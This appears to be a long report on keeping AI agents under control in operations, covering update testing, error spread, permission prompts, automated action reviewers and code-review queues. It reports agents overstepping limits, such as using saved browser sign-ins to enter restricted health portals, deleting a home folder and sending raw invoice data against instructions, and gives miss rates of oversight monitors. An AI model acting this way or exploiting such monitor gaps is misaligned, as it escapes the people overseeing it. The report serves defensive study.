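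The agent's owner should be responsible for these tests, and operations and security staff should supply cases from their own incidents. The vendor has to test the changes that customers can't see. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's built-in instructions and releases riskier changes gradually.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. Ordinary change control would miss the release because nobody inside the company made a change. Suspension is reasonable for an agent that can delete data or change permissions, but a team that suspends its on-call agent needs engineers ready to take over.

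*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for these tests, the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Suppose the photograph company replays 200 old alerts. For each one, the agent can repair the fault, call an engineer or do nothing, and the updated agent chooses differently from the old version in 14 cases. D is then 14/200, or 7%. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because some of the changes may be improvements, but an engineer should read all 14. D doesn't measure changes within one type of outcome. If the old version repaired the firewall by adding one address range and the new version repairs it by admitting the whole internet, both count as "repair", so the test also has to check the rule the agent wrote.

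## How fast an agent's mistake spreads

Agents' mistakes may spread faster than people's, because an agent that finds a powerful credential can use it faster than a person could, and a team may be running many agents at once. Researchers have counted how often agents act, followed errors from one AI component to the next, and recorded how long the errors went unnoticed. But no known study compares how fast mistakes spread when agents and people have the same access to the same systems. Gaps in public incident records may be one reason.

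### How one error becomes many

An agent can work fast enough to repeat an error many times before anyone notices. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. One repair attempt used 943 tool calls in 71 minutes, or about 13 a minute. Nearly half of those calls only read or searched files. Agents on other platforms may work at a different pace.

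Shared credentials let an agent's mistake do more damage and make it harder to stop. If ten agents use one key, revoking it after one agent's mistake also stops the nine that were working properly, so an engineer may hesitate.

Agents can also get stuck repeating themselves. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, an agent assigned to check other agents' work made the same call 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so no error-based alarm could have gone off. Repetition does more harm when each call has an effect outside the system. In *AI code quality*, Hall (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a retry to a payment request without an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the payment service recognise a duplicate. If the first request went through but the reply got lost, the customer pays twice.

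Programs that all retry at the same time can keep a service down. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which 100 requests switched at once from a failed AI provider to a backup that might accept only 15 a minute. The backup rejected most of them, and the rejected requests all retried after two seconds, so the limit never had time to reset. Random waiting times solve this by spreading out the retries.

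Errors also pass between agents when one accepts another's wrong output as valid input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this is harder to catch when both agents run on the same model. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, a fault in two software components set off repairs to five, and three of those repairs broke working code.

But an error doesn't always grow as it passes between agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of arranging agents and treats it as possible for the next agent to amplify, weaken or correct an error. The tasks were knowledge and reasoning questions, so the results are only weak evidence of how errors spread through live servers.

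Finally, agents can make the same mistake without any contact. One bad line in a shared configuration file can mislead every agent that loads it. Agents can also make the same mistake just because they face the same situation. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals, and tested five models from four companies. In 14 of 15 runs, the model used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area. A team that uses models from several vendors therefore can't assume that their errors will be independent.

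### Evidence from 150 incidents

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in live systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports. Every incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

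| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, which finds documents for the model | 38 | The search index no longer matches the current data |
| Generation, in which the model writes its answer | 31 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up other requests |
| Orchestration, which coordinates the steps | 28 | A failed step retries endlessly |
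| Integration, which passes data between components | 24 | A number changes slightly when it moves between programs |

In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component got worse as it passed through others. These failures often started with a slow tool. In eight of ten such cases, one slow tool cut the system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes because waiting requests used up memory and blocked the rest. One retry loop ran over a weekend and cost $2,400.

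Crashes took an average of 12 minutes to notice, but silent failures, in which the system kept running and gave wrong results, took 4.2 days. Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents. In one, a scheduled job changed how a system indexed its documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days before a user complained.

Outsiders can't check the 53 private reports, which came from a small number of organisations. The public reports come disproportionately from two projects, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Many of the systems answered questions and did not change servers, and nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble. The 34% is therefore not the chance that an agent's error will spread. The study also doesn't compare agents with people.

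### A simple model of spread

The following formula is only an illustration:

H = r × p × (d + s)

H is the number of harmful actions before the work stops, r is the action rate, and p is the share of actions that do harm. The time until someone notices is d, and the time it then takes to stop the work is s.

Suppose the photograph company wants to delete unused picture folders, but its instructions define "unused" badly, so 10% of the folders deleted are ones a customer needs. An engineer deletes one folder every two minutes. An agent deletes 13 a minute, the pace of the repair attempt above. In both cases, the company takes 12 minutes to notice the problem and another 8 to stop the work.

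- **Engineer:** 0.5 × 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 1 harmful deletion
- **Agent:** 13 × 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 26 harmful deletions

The agent does 26 times as much damage only because it works 26 times as fast. Ten agents with the same instructions would make 260 harmful deletions. If nobody noticed the mistake for 4.2 days, one agent working around the clock would make about 7,900, and an engineer working eight hours a day would make about 100.

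These results depend on everything except speed being equal. An agent might make fewer errors than the engineer, or a monitoring program might catch them sooner. Wang and colleagues' harm rates can't be used for p because they are per run, not per action.

The formula also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. PocketOS lost its database to a single command in nine seconds, too quickly for faster detection to have helped.

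### An outage caused by ordinary automation

Ordinary software can also spread an error faster than people can stop it. In October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, became unreachable in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to a timing fault in the software that maintained the service's network addresses:

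1. One copy of the program started to apply a list of addresses. It checked once, at the start, that the list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer list and started a clean-up job to delete old ones.
3. The delayed copy then replaced the new list with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date.
4. The clean-up job deleted the old list, which was now in use. All the addresses disappeared immediately, and the automation could not restore them.

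Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses 107 minutes later. But the disruption lasted more than 14 hours, partly because of retries. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and new attempts joined the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines to clear the queue.

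Hall points out that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. Agents therefore did not introduce the problems of outdated information, immediate deletion and piled-up retries, though they may be harder to correct afterwards. AWS could switch the program off worldwide and fix a specific timing fault, but Shaikh and colleagues note that an agent restarted from a saved point works out its actions again, so it may behave differently.

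### The outages of November 2026

The published evidence doesn't implicate agents in a series of outages in November 2026, although the outages raised suspicions about them. Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours from 12 November. The company called it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. Microsoft sells agents, so its denial alone would be weak evidence, but it also published a detailed explanation.

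A worldwide failure can evidently develop in less than two hours without an AI agent. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in that time. Extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service, triggered a software defect that had been present since July, while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too.

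On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Old network equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds while a contractor installed a new router. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes the agency's head as finding "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators had not yet established the root cause.

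Other organisations said much less. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update and the National Security Agency routine maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). These explanations don't show whether a person or an agent made the changes.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages, because companies are hurrying to repair thousands of software flaws that AI models recently found. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outages to this increase in repairs. That explanation fits the FAA outage less well, since the FAA was replacing old cables. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages (*US officials say recent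 tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### Safeguards that slow, stop or reverse actions

The table applies each safeguard to the folder example, in which one agent made 26 harmful deletions. The settings are invented.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 2 deletions a minute | Action rate | 4 harmful deletions |
| Warning that halves the share of wrong deletions | Share that do harm | 13 |
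| Circuit breaker that stops the agent after one minute | Detection and stopping time | About 1 |
| Access that staff can revoke in one minute, not eight | Stopping time | About 17 |
| Staged release to one agent before the other nine | Number of agents affected | 26, not 260 |
| Delayed deletion | Lasting damage | Still 26, but staff can restore the folders |

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. *SPOQ* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. Teams can also limit only the dangerous actions and let an agent read logs without a limit. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

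Limits also cause failures when uncoordinated agents share one allowance. In tests against a simulated server, *HiveMind* (2026) found that 72% to 100% of agents failed once ten or more competed for the same allowance. Making them take turns cut the failure rate to between 0% and 18%, but the work took longer.

A circuit breaker cuts off a component that seems to be failing. Paul and Nandy's breaker tripped after five errors in 30 seconds and gave the other components a prepared fallback response so they did not keep waiting. This reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. They tested it on only one six-component system with small, older models, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

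An error count would have missed the agent that made 54 calls, because the calls succeeded. Shaikh and colleagues' platform now stops an agent after four identical calls, which would have taken that agent less than a minute. But a circuit breaker like this needs a reliable sign that the agent is stuck. One of the platform's breakers relied only on the name of the failing check. That name stayed the same while the agent was fixing the code, so the breaker always tripped on the third round. One run went from six working components to three, even though the agent was making progress.

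In a staged release, a team gives a new instruction to one agent first so that the team can catch a fault before the other agents repeat it. This works only if the fault shows up during the trial. Microsoft released the change behind its November outage gradually over several weeks, but the change caused no visible problem for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

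Staging also takes time that a security team may not have. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a Microsoft executive wants urgent security fixes in place worldwide within an hour of detection. A recent one took five to six days. A one-hour release would leave very little time to watch the first servers.

Delayed deletion means that a system hides data or marks it for removal, then erases it only after a waiting period, such as Railway's 48 hours. In the DynamoDB outage, the clean-up job immediately deleted the list of addresses. A delay might have kept the service reachable through some of the old addresses, though AWS does not include this among its remedies.

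An agent can also work on a copy of the files, so a team can discard its changes if a check fails. Shaikh and colleagues' platform does this, but some effects still occurred outside the copy, including database entries, installed packages and paid calls to AI models. In one case, a log outside the copy kept events from earlier attempts, and a correct program failed its test because the test counted those events too. Discarding the copy can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, so those actions need a check for duplicates or a person's approval beforehand.

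A change can also become harder to reverse over time. During a Microsoft outage, the company's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a defect that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

To stop an agent, a team may have to cancel its credentials, end its running session and cancel any jobs it has already started. Cancelling the credentials alone may not be enough, because some systems accept a token until it expires. The team should practise on a staging copy by giving the agent a harmless repetitive task, revoking its access and counting the actions that still go through. The time until the last action is s in the formula. The on-call engineer should be able to do all of this alone at night.

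## Can people approve an agent's actions one at a time?

A permission prompt makes the agent wait until a person allows an action, so the person can stop a mistake before it does damage. This works for a handful of requests, but agents may make dozens or hundreds a day, and many people soon approve them without looking closely. In a test with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

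### Four ways to give permission

Suppose an agent at the photograph company tries to delete a folder of old test pictures. The permissions the team has set for the agent determine what happens next.

| Method | When a person decides | What happens to the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Just before the action | The agent waits until an engineer allows or refuses the deletion |
| Standing rules | In advance, for a whole class of actions | The harness allows the deletion, refuses it or asks, depending on the rule |
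| Automated review | Only if the reviewing model doesn't settle the matter | A second AI model allows or blocks the deletion |
| Approval of everything | Once, at the start | The agent deletes the folder |

Many products combine these methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read files, search them and edit inside the project folder without review. Developers can check and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a second model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When this model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes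 over.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex. The reviewing model checks only the actions that the agent tries to take outside its sandbox.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals had three main goals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. Every proposal addressed at least one of these, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

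The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, but otherwise they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, and some may have changed since.

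### What people do with the prompts

Software practitioners say they check some requests more closely than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). Three-quarters checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. But a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

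*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, with less reassuring results. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, and 21% often did so when agents asked to read passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully read the code that agents write, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at what the agents asked to do.

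Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

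These surveys record what volunteers say about themselves, but usage data show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Their standing rules are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are almost as permissive. Both figures appear to be shares of all these users. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

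Kapner and colleagues found such broad rules in very few public project setups, so people may keep most of them in their personal settings. If so, a security team that scans the company's repositories would miss them.

### A test of attention

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

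Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or about 90%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Amazon's Eric Brandwine had described this decline from experience. But testers missed about five in six even at the start, so approval fatigue explains only part of the failure.

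Anthropic sells auto mode. The testers in the experiment had none of their own code at stake, and an engineer with a live database to protect would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who chose different modes may also have been doing different work.

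### Why a short command is hard to judge

Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge a command. The approval prompt usually shows the command, but that may not reveal what the program it starts will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs the instructions in the file setup.py, but the prompt doesn't show them. `cargo build` is a routine command for building a Rust program, but outside packages that the program uses can run their own scripts during the build. A malicious script could read the developer's private login key.

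An agent can also issue a harmful command by mistake. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On many systems an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for approving everything.) Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reported problems. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision; some involved both. Review was seldom the only thing that failed, since the model contributed to 168 of the 290 problems and the harness to 218. The collection can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. It also includes 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated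 harm.

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell that an action is harmful without knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier to see the problem.

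### An experiment with standing rules

If people are bad at answering prompts, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

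One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
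|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The agent completed 94% of the necessary actions when people approved each one and 97% with automated review. Completion was also high with standing rules. The rules saved 13 seconds compared with individual approval, but that difference could be due to chance.

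The rules did poorly largely because people avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Writing rules may have made people trust the remaining prompts more, but the experiment can't show why they approved a larger share.

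The automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. When a second model detects a problem and then asks a person, the outcome therefore still depends on that person's answer. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of that dependence by sending the refusal back to the agent.

The results may not carry over to engineers. Participants had nothing to lose, and some of the overreach was arguably welcome, since most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, although the result was similar when they were excluded. A developer who writes "never delete anything in production" would be better protected than most of these participants were, provided the harness enforces the rule.

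### When more requests make a system less safe

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more actions to a reviewer can reduce safety. Each harmless request uses up attention that the reviewer needs for harmful ones. Past some point, fatigue causes the reviewer to miss more harm than the extra requests reveal.

In Turan's model, a reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. If the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, the chance r of catching a harmful action at request number n is:

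- r = 1, for the first 25 requests
- r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − 25), for requests 26 to 65
- r = 0.2, for all later requests

Suppose the photograph company's agents take 200 actions a day, five of them harmful. A filter sends the actions that look riskiest to an engineer, and the harmful actions are spread evenly through the day. The numbers in the table's first two columns are invented, and those in the other two are calculated with Turan's formula.

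| Requests sent to the engineer | Harmful actions among them | Share of those caught | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 87% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 38% | 1.9 |

The company does best by sending the engineer 50 requests, even though one harmful action then runs without anyone seeing it. This result depends on a decent filter. If the filter's top 50 included only two of the five harmful actions, the engineer would stop about 1.7 of them, and sending all 200 requests would be slightly better.

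Turan ran the same kind of calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

Only some of these results were measured. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand and recorded how software, mainly an AI model, scored their risk. Three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, also labelled the actions and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Turan simulated the reviewer's fatigue, and acknowledges that the formula assumed in the simulation leads to the finding that more requests can be less safe.

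Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, supports the assumption that the engineer catches a smaller share of harmful actions as requests accumulate, but not that the engineer catches all of them at first. If the engineer in the example catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would stop about 0.7 harmful actions a day with 50 requests and 0.4 with 200. Fewer requests are still better, but the large majority of harmful actions get through in both cases, so asking less often isn't enough on its own.

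### How often automated review is wrong

Automated review avoids human fatigue, but it still misses dangerous actions. The table shows the results that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their own products.

| Product | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
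| Claude Code auto mode | The 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an outside safety firm, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |

The tests used different cases, so they can't show which product is better. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real work but represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

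Needless refusals were rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in internal use.

Simon Willison points out on his blog that auto mode, which blocks 89% of harmful commands, still lets 11% through. Auto mode is a large improvement for a developer who has switched off all the approval prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it may be a step backwards for someone who really does read every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security.

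### Fewer prompts, and better ones

The simplest way to cut approval prompts is to let agents do harmless work without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, advises teams to adjust the sandbox first if their agents send too many mundane actions for review. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but automated review did so for only three.

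A team can also ask people to approve bigger decisions, such as plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may need more correction, but people evidently engage with them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should let a user rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. That would help when an agent responds to a refusal by trying another way to get the same result.

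Hossain and colleagues tested whether clearer prompts lead to better decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who saw this display approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

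Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance. Better decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds for the fourth display and 16 for the conventional prompt. At 100 requests a day, that is 55 minutes of reading instead of 27. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers an advantage over most engineers, who see a smaller share.

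Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to show whether an action is reversible. Zhong and colleagues go further and let the user decide after the agent has acted. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user reviews what happened instead of guessing what a command will do. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

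Like any working copy, this one can't undo a sent email or a payment. It also can't undo the exposure of a password once an agent has read it, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files. Approval in advance makes the most sense for actions like these, and for permanent deletions and changes to who has access. Teams may also find it easier to define which actions are irreversible than which are risky, since even Turan's three AI personas often disagreed about risk.

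If an engineer gets five such requests a day, reading each one for 33 seconds takes less than three minutes in total. But even with Hossain and colleagues' best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. A database that a company can't do without therefore also needs a delay on deletion or a backup the agent cannot reach.

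## Can people review the code that agents write?

Reviewing a pull request should be easier than answering a permission prompt, because the work is finished, the reviewer can read all of it, and nothing enters the main code until someone merges it. In popular open-source projects, agents' merged changes caused about as many bugs as people's did. But agents can write changes faster than colleagues can read them, which leaves many waiting a long time and some merged unread.

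### Why a nearly full queue is so slow

Suppose the reviewers at the photograph company can handle 20 changes a week, or one every two working hours. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time between opening a change and finishing its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a week and λ is the number that arrive.

| Changes arriving per week | Average time to finish a review | Average number waiting or under review |
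|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 weeks (4 working hours) | 1 |
| 15 | 0.2 weeks (8 hours) | 3 |
| 18 | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) | 9 |
| 19 | 1 week (40 hours) | 19 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 changes to 19 almost doubles the work, but each change takes ten times as long to get through review. This is because reviewers go from being busy half the time, when they can catch up after a bad day, to being busy 95% of the time, when they hardly ever can.

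The model assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It treats the reviewers as one person who takes changes in order and never skips a review, and assumes that nobody gives up because the queue is long. Real teams break all of these assumptions. Waits are longer when an agent opens a dozen pull requests at once and shorter when changes arrive evenly spaced. But waits still rise steeply as reviewers near full capacity, as long as arrivals or review times vary unpredictably.

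Agents can push a team up this curve quickly. Anthropic's engineers reported 67% more pull requests per person per day in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The same increase would take the photograph company from 10 changes a week to 16.7 and raise the time per change from 4 hours to 12. If the company had started at 12 changes a week, the increase would give its reviewers more than they could finish. In a JetBrains survey covered by Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, teams that use AI said the volume of generated changes slows their reviews.

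### Changes that wait

In practice, reviewers choose what to read next, and they seem to leave agents' changes until last. LinearB, which sells software that measures and automates code review, collected 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams for *AI in software development* (2026). Reviewers took 17.6 hours to start on agents' changes, compared with 3.4 hours for changes made without AI, but then finished the agents' changes faster. Only 32.7% of AI pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those made without AI.

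If reviewers took changes in order, those from agents and those from people would wait about equally long in any one team. LinearB's *The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026) attributes the low merge rates of agents' pull requests to a lack of ownership, since a pull request tends to stay unmerged when no engineer is responsible for it. This is plausible, but reviewers may also expect poor work from agents, and some of these changes may have been experiments that nobody needed.

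That second article uses a separate set of 2.7 million pull requests, which 83,000 developers at 253 organisations opened between February and May 2026. The share of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days varied widely between companies. It was at least 79% in the top 10% of companies and at least 37% in the top 60%. For changes by people alone, the top 10% of companies merged at least 92%. Only a small share of pull requests came from agents at most companies, and 4.7% was enough to put a company in the top tenth for agent use.

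Developers who used AI on at least three-quarters of their coding days typically merged almost twice as many changes as a year earlier, but the share of their pull requests that merged fell by 4.4%. LinearB takes this as a sign that the bottleneck has moved to review and testing, though that conclusion also helps it sell its products.

### Changes that nobody reviews

A team can also shorten the queue by skipping reviews. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The first column of figures is from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) and the second, based on the latest 12 months of data, is from Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026).

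| Measure | Change in data to March 2026 | Change in later data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per merged change | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Merges without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Time in testing | +33.7% | +300.6% |

In the earlier data, the median time in review also rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its old level. Larger changes probably account for some of that. If reading time grows in proportion to size, changes that are 51% larger would cut the photograph company's reviewing capacity from 20 a week to about 13. A team that receives 15 a week would then fall behind even if the number of changes stayed the same.

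The 242.7% rise in incidents per change is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and each developer merged 16.2% more changes. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per change would have risen by about 36%. Faros included any measure for which at least six companies supplied data, so different figures may come from different groups of companies. Faros is also wrong to interpret the ratio as the probability that a change causes an incident, because incidents have other causes too.

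Faros found that bugs per developer rose by 54%, after a 9% rise in its 2025 report. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, misreports these increases as a defect rate that rose from 9% to 54%.

The later figure of 14.5% is probably a small rise from an already higher level, because many teams used AI heavily at the start of those 12 months. It doesn't mean that changes are as safe as they were before AI. The growth in unreviewed merges is more worrying because it sped up.

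Faros can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that happened as AI use grew, such as layoffs or better recording of incidents. In the earlier data, agents working without a person opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so Faros mostly measured people working with AI tools, and its prediction that unsupervised agents would do much worse is a guess.

AI code may also make reviewers overconfident. Faros cites a New Relic survey in which 94% of 200 technology leaders rated AI code above human code at review, while 78% of their organisations had more incidents. Faros attributes this to AI code being tidy, well named and consistent with the code around it. An agent's mistakes can be in code that looks like an expert's, so reviewers may not get the warning that a beginner's untidy code often gives them.

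### Builds recover while unfinished work grows

CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests other companies' code. Its *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that the share of pipeline runs on the main code that succeeded rose from 70.8% in the first quarter to 76.7% in the second, though it had been in the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. The recovery continued in August, when CircleCI analysed more than 22 million runs. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that teams were also repairing broken builds sooner.

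Since the first quarter, activity had risen by 40% on feature branches (the separate copies of the code where developers work before merging) and by 17% on the main code. But the typical team wasn't delivering more. The median project still ran its main pipeline about 1.7 times a day. CircleCI suspects that teams are starting more work than they finish.

Confident Commit explains the cost with Little's law, which holds for any stable queue:

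average time in progress = average number in progress / number finished per week

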